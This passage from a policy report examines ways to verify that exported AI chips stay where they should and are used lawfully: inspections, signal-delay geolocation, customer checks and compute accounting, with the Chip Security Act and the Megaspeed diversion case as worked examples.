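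Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be in use within about a year and rated how reliably each would expose a violation. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 methods by how close they are to working. The table combines the ratings for the main methods.

| Question | Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
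| Where is the chip? | On-site inspection | High | Usable now |
| | Inspection by video | Medium | – |
| | Random return of chips | High | – |
| | Signal delay | High | Near-term |
| Who is the customer? | Identity and ownership checks | Medium | Near-term |
| What is it for? | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low | – |
| | Billing and allocation records | Medium | Usable now |
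| | Power monitoring | – | Usable now for rough estimates |
| | Metering built into the chip | – | Needs research |

The effectiveness ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, not the result of tests.

### Is the chip where it should be?

An inspector visits the data centre and compares the serial numbers on a sample of machines with a list of what should be there. Good lists are scarce, because BIS's export filings show what a company has received over the years but not what is in a building today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The validated end-user programme for data centres required both logs and reports twice a year, but BIS abolished it in November.

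Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that were already gone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs. Their "high" rating makes sense only for inspections that check this.

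Live video is cheaper, and an auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. But AI can now generate convincing video, so the auditor needs cameras that cryptographically sign their footage.

BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that a request for n chips includes at least one of the missing ones is

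1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a request for 50 has a 92 per cent chance of exposing the loss. If 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so providing a small sample wouldn't disturb them much. It would be more awkward with the GB300 systems planned for Abu Dhabi, where several chips share a board. BIS would also need a registry of who owns each chip, which doesn't exist yet.

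The signal-delay method relies on the same speed limit that delays answers to distant users. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key, which proves which chip answered. Each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 150 km between the server and the chip, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is faster than signals travel through fibre.

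Suppose a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip in 10 ms. The chip is within 1,500 km, whatever route the signal took, so it isn't in China, whose nearest border is about 2,400 km away. Ruling out Iran is much harder because its coast is only about 240 km from Abu Dhabi. The reply would have to arrive within 1.6 ms, and the chip might need that long just to sign it.

A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has moved, because congestion or an indirect route can delay a signal even from the building next door. Someone who controls the network or a landmark server can also falsify the result. The method works only once the chip is connected, so it can't find chips on a ship or in a warehouse.

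Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same original study, puts setup and maintenance over several years at less than $1 million. Even $12.5 million a year is very small compared with the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for one gigawatt of Stargate UAE.

### The Chip Security Act

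Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

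Other evidence supports Foster. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it introduced in December 2025, can show which country a customer's chips are in. It is therefore hard to call location checks infeasible when customers cooperate, though they seem untested on customers who are trying to hide something.

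The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by early December. As of November the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

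The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose signal checks or settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and that an operator with notice can move equipment before the auditors come. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The act's value will depend heavily on which mechanism the department picks.

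### The case of Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, mainly to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, but moving the chips into China would have needed a licence.

Bloomberg added up Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half of them, or at least 68,000, were Blackwell chips. Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centres in 2025 found only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Cases against Megaspeed, the Singapore firm tied to Jensen Huang’s brief ouster*, which summarises reporting by several news organisations.

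Nvidia told Bloomberg that its staff had seen the earlier imports in Megaspeed's warehouses and that nobody had diverted them, but it wouldn't say whether the numbers matched. Two data-centre operators disputed Nvidia's account of Megaspeed servers at their sites. If the chips were in warehouses, signal checks would not have found them.

The gap in the count is well documented, but diversion is still an allegation. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that some of Megaspeed's servers had gone on to a Shanghai technology company in breach of American rules. Bloomberg had found inconsistencies but no evidence of diversion, and Nvidia said its own inquiry found none. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

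The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges and doesn't include the inspectors' findings.

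On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, to its blacklist, the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted a chip. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations and says the United States has given it only limited help, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

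MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The dates support her, since the blacklisting came 17 months after the inspection. In the meantime, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than $800 million of controlled Nvidia technology, mostly from companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, according to trade records obtained by The New York Times. Nvidia said the department had let it ship some repair parts.

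### Who is the customer?

Checks on identity and ownership start with documents showing the customer's registration, owners, directors, addresses and planned use of the chips. The seller compares the names with American blacklists. For risky customers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend adding software that searches company filings for hidden links, though the quality of its results depends on the quality of the filings.

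Megaspeed shows how hard this can be. It began as the Singapore arm of a Chinese games company, which sold it to a firm in the British Virgin Islands in March 2023. That November it passed to a Singapore shell company, and four days later Nvidia made it an official cloud partner. Company registries list one person as chief executive, while American and Singaporean authorities say somebody else held the job in 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, studied the ownership and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and a chip seller working to a deadline is unlikely to find out more.

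A check made before a sale can also go out of date when the buyer changes owners or the data centre changes tenants. Independent auditors could test whether sellers keep checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a more direct approach that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreigner training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks also rested on a 2021 order, so they could have gone ahead, but no final rule is known to have followed.

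The November 2026 rule regulates the supply of chips to foreign data centres, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the cloud provider to identify that company.

G42's Regulated Technology Environment is meant to keep controlled chips, and the people allowed to use them, apart from the rest of its business. According to Avellar and Grunewald, G42 is also developing an "assurance framework" for the Pax Silica countries that is supposed to show what customers use computing power for. Either could be a serious safeguard, but no independent audit of either is known to be public. G42 would make a stronger case by publishing how many customers it refused and letting an outsider check a sample of those it accepted.

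Even a perfect check on G42's direct customers would stop at tenants such as OpenAI and reveal nothing about the tenants' own customers.

### What is the computation for?

A cloud company's bills and allocation records show how many chips each customer had, and when. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for turning them into an amount of computation:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

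Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and utilisation is 40 per cent, meaning that the chips reach that share of their peak 16-bit speed:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a tenth of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The customer would need 292 days to reach it with the same chips.

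The result is less precise than it looks. If the true utilisation were 20 per cent, the total would halve. If it were 60 per cent and the auditor used the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, the total would triple. The same bills can therefore give totals that differ by a factor of six, so an auditor has to choose the assumptions in advance. The bill's figure of 720,000 chip-hours is much more certain.

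If the customer rents 200 chips from each of five companies, each company sees about 2 × 10²³ operations a month. A rule requiring companies to report any customer above 5 × 10²³ a month would miss this one, although its total is twice the limit. To catch it, the companies would have to pool their records, as banks do to detect fraud, and have ownership checks good enough to recognise the same customer under five account names.

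No such limit exists yet. To check compliance with the remote access rule, an auditor needs the largest number of chips that restricted-country companies had at any one moment, not the monthly total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reports twice a year. These would help BIS punish a violation, but they would often arrive after a 30-day training run had ended.

Totals also don't show what the customer was doing. A customer could use the same 10²⁴ operations to train a weather model, design a weapon or answer questions about loans. An auditor can check whether the use fits the customer's business, for example by asking why a small biology laboratory needs 1,000 chips, but a front company can choose a business that fits its use. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons design, may not need an unusual amount of computing power.

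Software can help tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, it would catch 19 of them and raise 49 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when customers disguise their jobs. Most training is also legal, so a correct alarm is only a reason to ask questions.

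Electricity use is a rougher check. At an illustrative 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1,000 chips draw 1.5 MW, which would be hard to notice in a 100 MW building. Power readings are better for checking large claims. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would have drawn about 200 MW if they had all been running, as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE.

Malaysia could make that comparison if it carries out its plan to have data centres disclose both chip imports and power use. If a company had imported 10,000 chips but drew only 2 MW, officials would have reason to ask why. The chips might be in storage, so officials would still need to visit the warehouse.

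More direct evidence would have to come from the chips themselves. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and produce a signed record of what ran there, without revealing the data. In April 2026 Ansari found that this didn't yet work across the many chips needed to train a large model. A tamper-resistant meter in the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, such meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. By then, most of the chips now going into Abu Dhabi will be obsolete.

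### Who would do the checking?

BIS polices exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, and AI chips are a small part of its work. Before 2025 it typically carried out a thousand or more end-use checks a year worldwide, across all kinds of goods. It doesn't appear to publish how many of these checks are at data centres, or how many inspectors it has for AI chips. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2024. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

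They therefore want private companies to do most of the checking. Suppliers would run the customer checks, chipmakers would run the location system, and accredited auditors would inspect data centres and send their findings to BIS. This would spread the work, but an auditor chosen and paid by the data centre has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections.

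The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, equivalent to 0.3 per cent of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, while Nvidia calls known diversion negligible. The number of known cases can't settle the argument, because it depends on how hard anyone has looked.

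BIS could make better use of its inspectors by sending them where cheaper checks reveal discrepancies. They should visit within days if a site has imported 20,000 chips but can account for only 5,000. A visit can wait if the site's chips respond to location signals, its power use fits its inventory and its tenants have clear owners.

### Privacy, cost, secrets and trust

Records of who rented chips can reveal a hospital's research or a newspaper's investigation, and Emirati agencies could demand them too. But the accounting formula doesn't use prompts, files or answers, only figures that cloud companies already keep for billing. If the reports named only customers above a size limit, the Nairobi bank would probably never appear in one. Customers would lose much more privacy if auditors wanted to know what a computation was for, since that may mean looking at the customer's code or data.

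The cost of checking would burden small operators most, because a company with 500 chips has to investigate an owner's background as carefully as one with 50,000. Limits based on size would spare many small operators, but smugglers would also learn which size of order attracts the least attention. Random checks on a few small buyers would make that knowledge less useful.

Developers worry that rivals could learn trade secrets from usage records. If a rival saw that a developer had reserved 50,000 chips for three months, it could infer a good deal about the developer's next model. To limit what is disclosed, an auditor could see the full logs and report only whether the customer had stayed within the rules. Foreign companies may doubt that an auditor accredited by BIS would keep their secrets from American competitors, so the auditor's contract would need substantial penalties for leaks.

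Host countries' larger objection is that the United States would control the monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chip registries and customer checks as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. A host that agreed to a registry to stop smuggling might find that others wanted to use it for broader controls like these. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent and can't switch off a reactor from abroad.

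The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, not disable them. The UAE could run some of the landmark servers and see the same results as Washington, which would make false accusations harder. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Washington might then be able to shut down hospital computers in a country that had accepted location checks in 2026. The UAE would have good reason to ask for a written promise that the location system will never be able to shut down chips.
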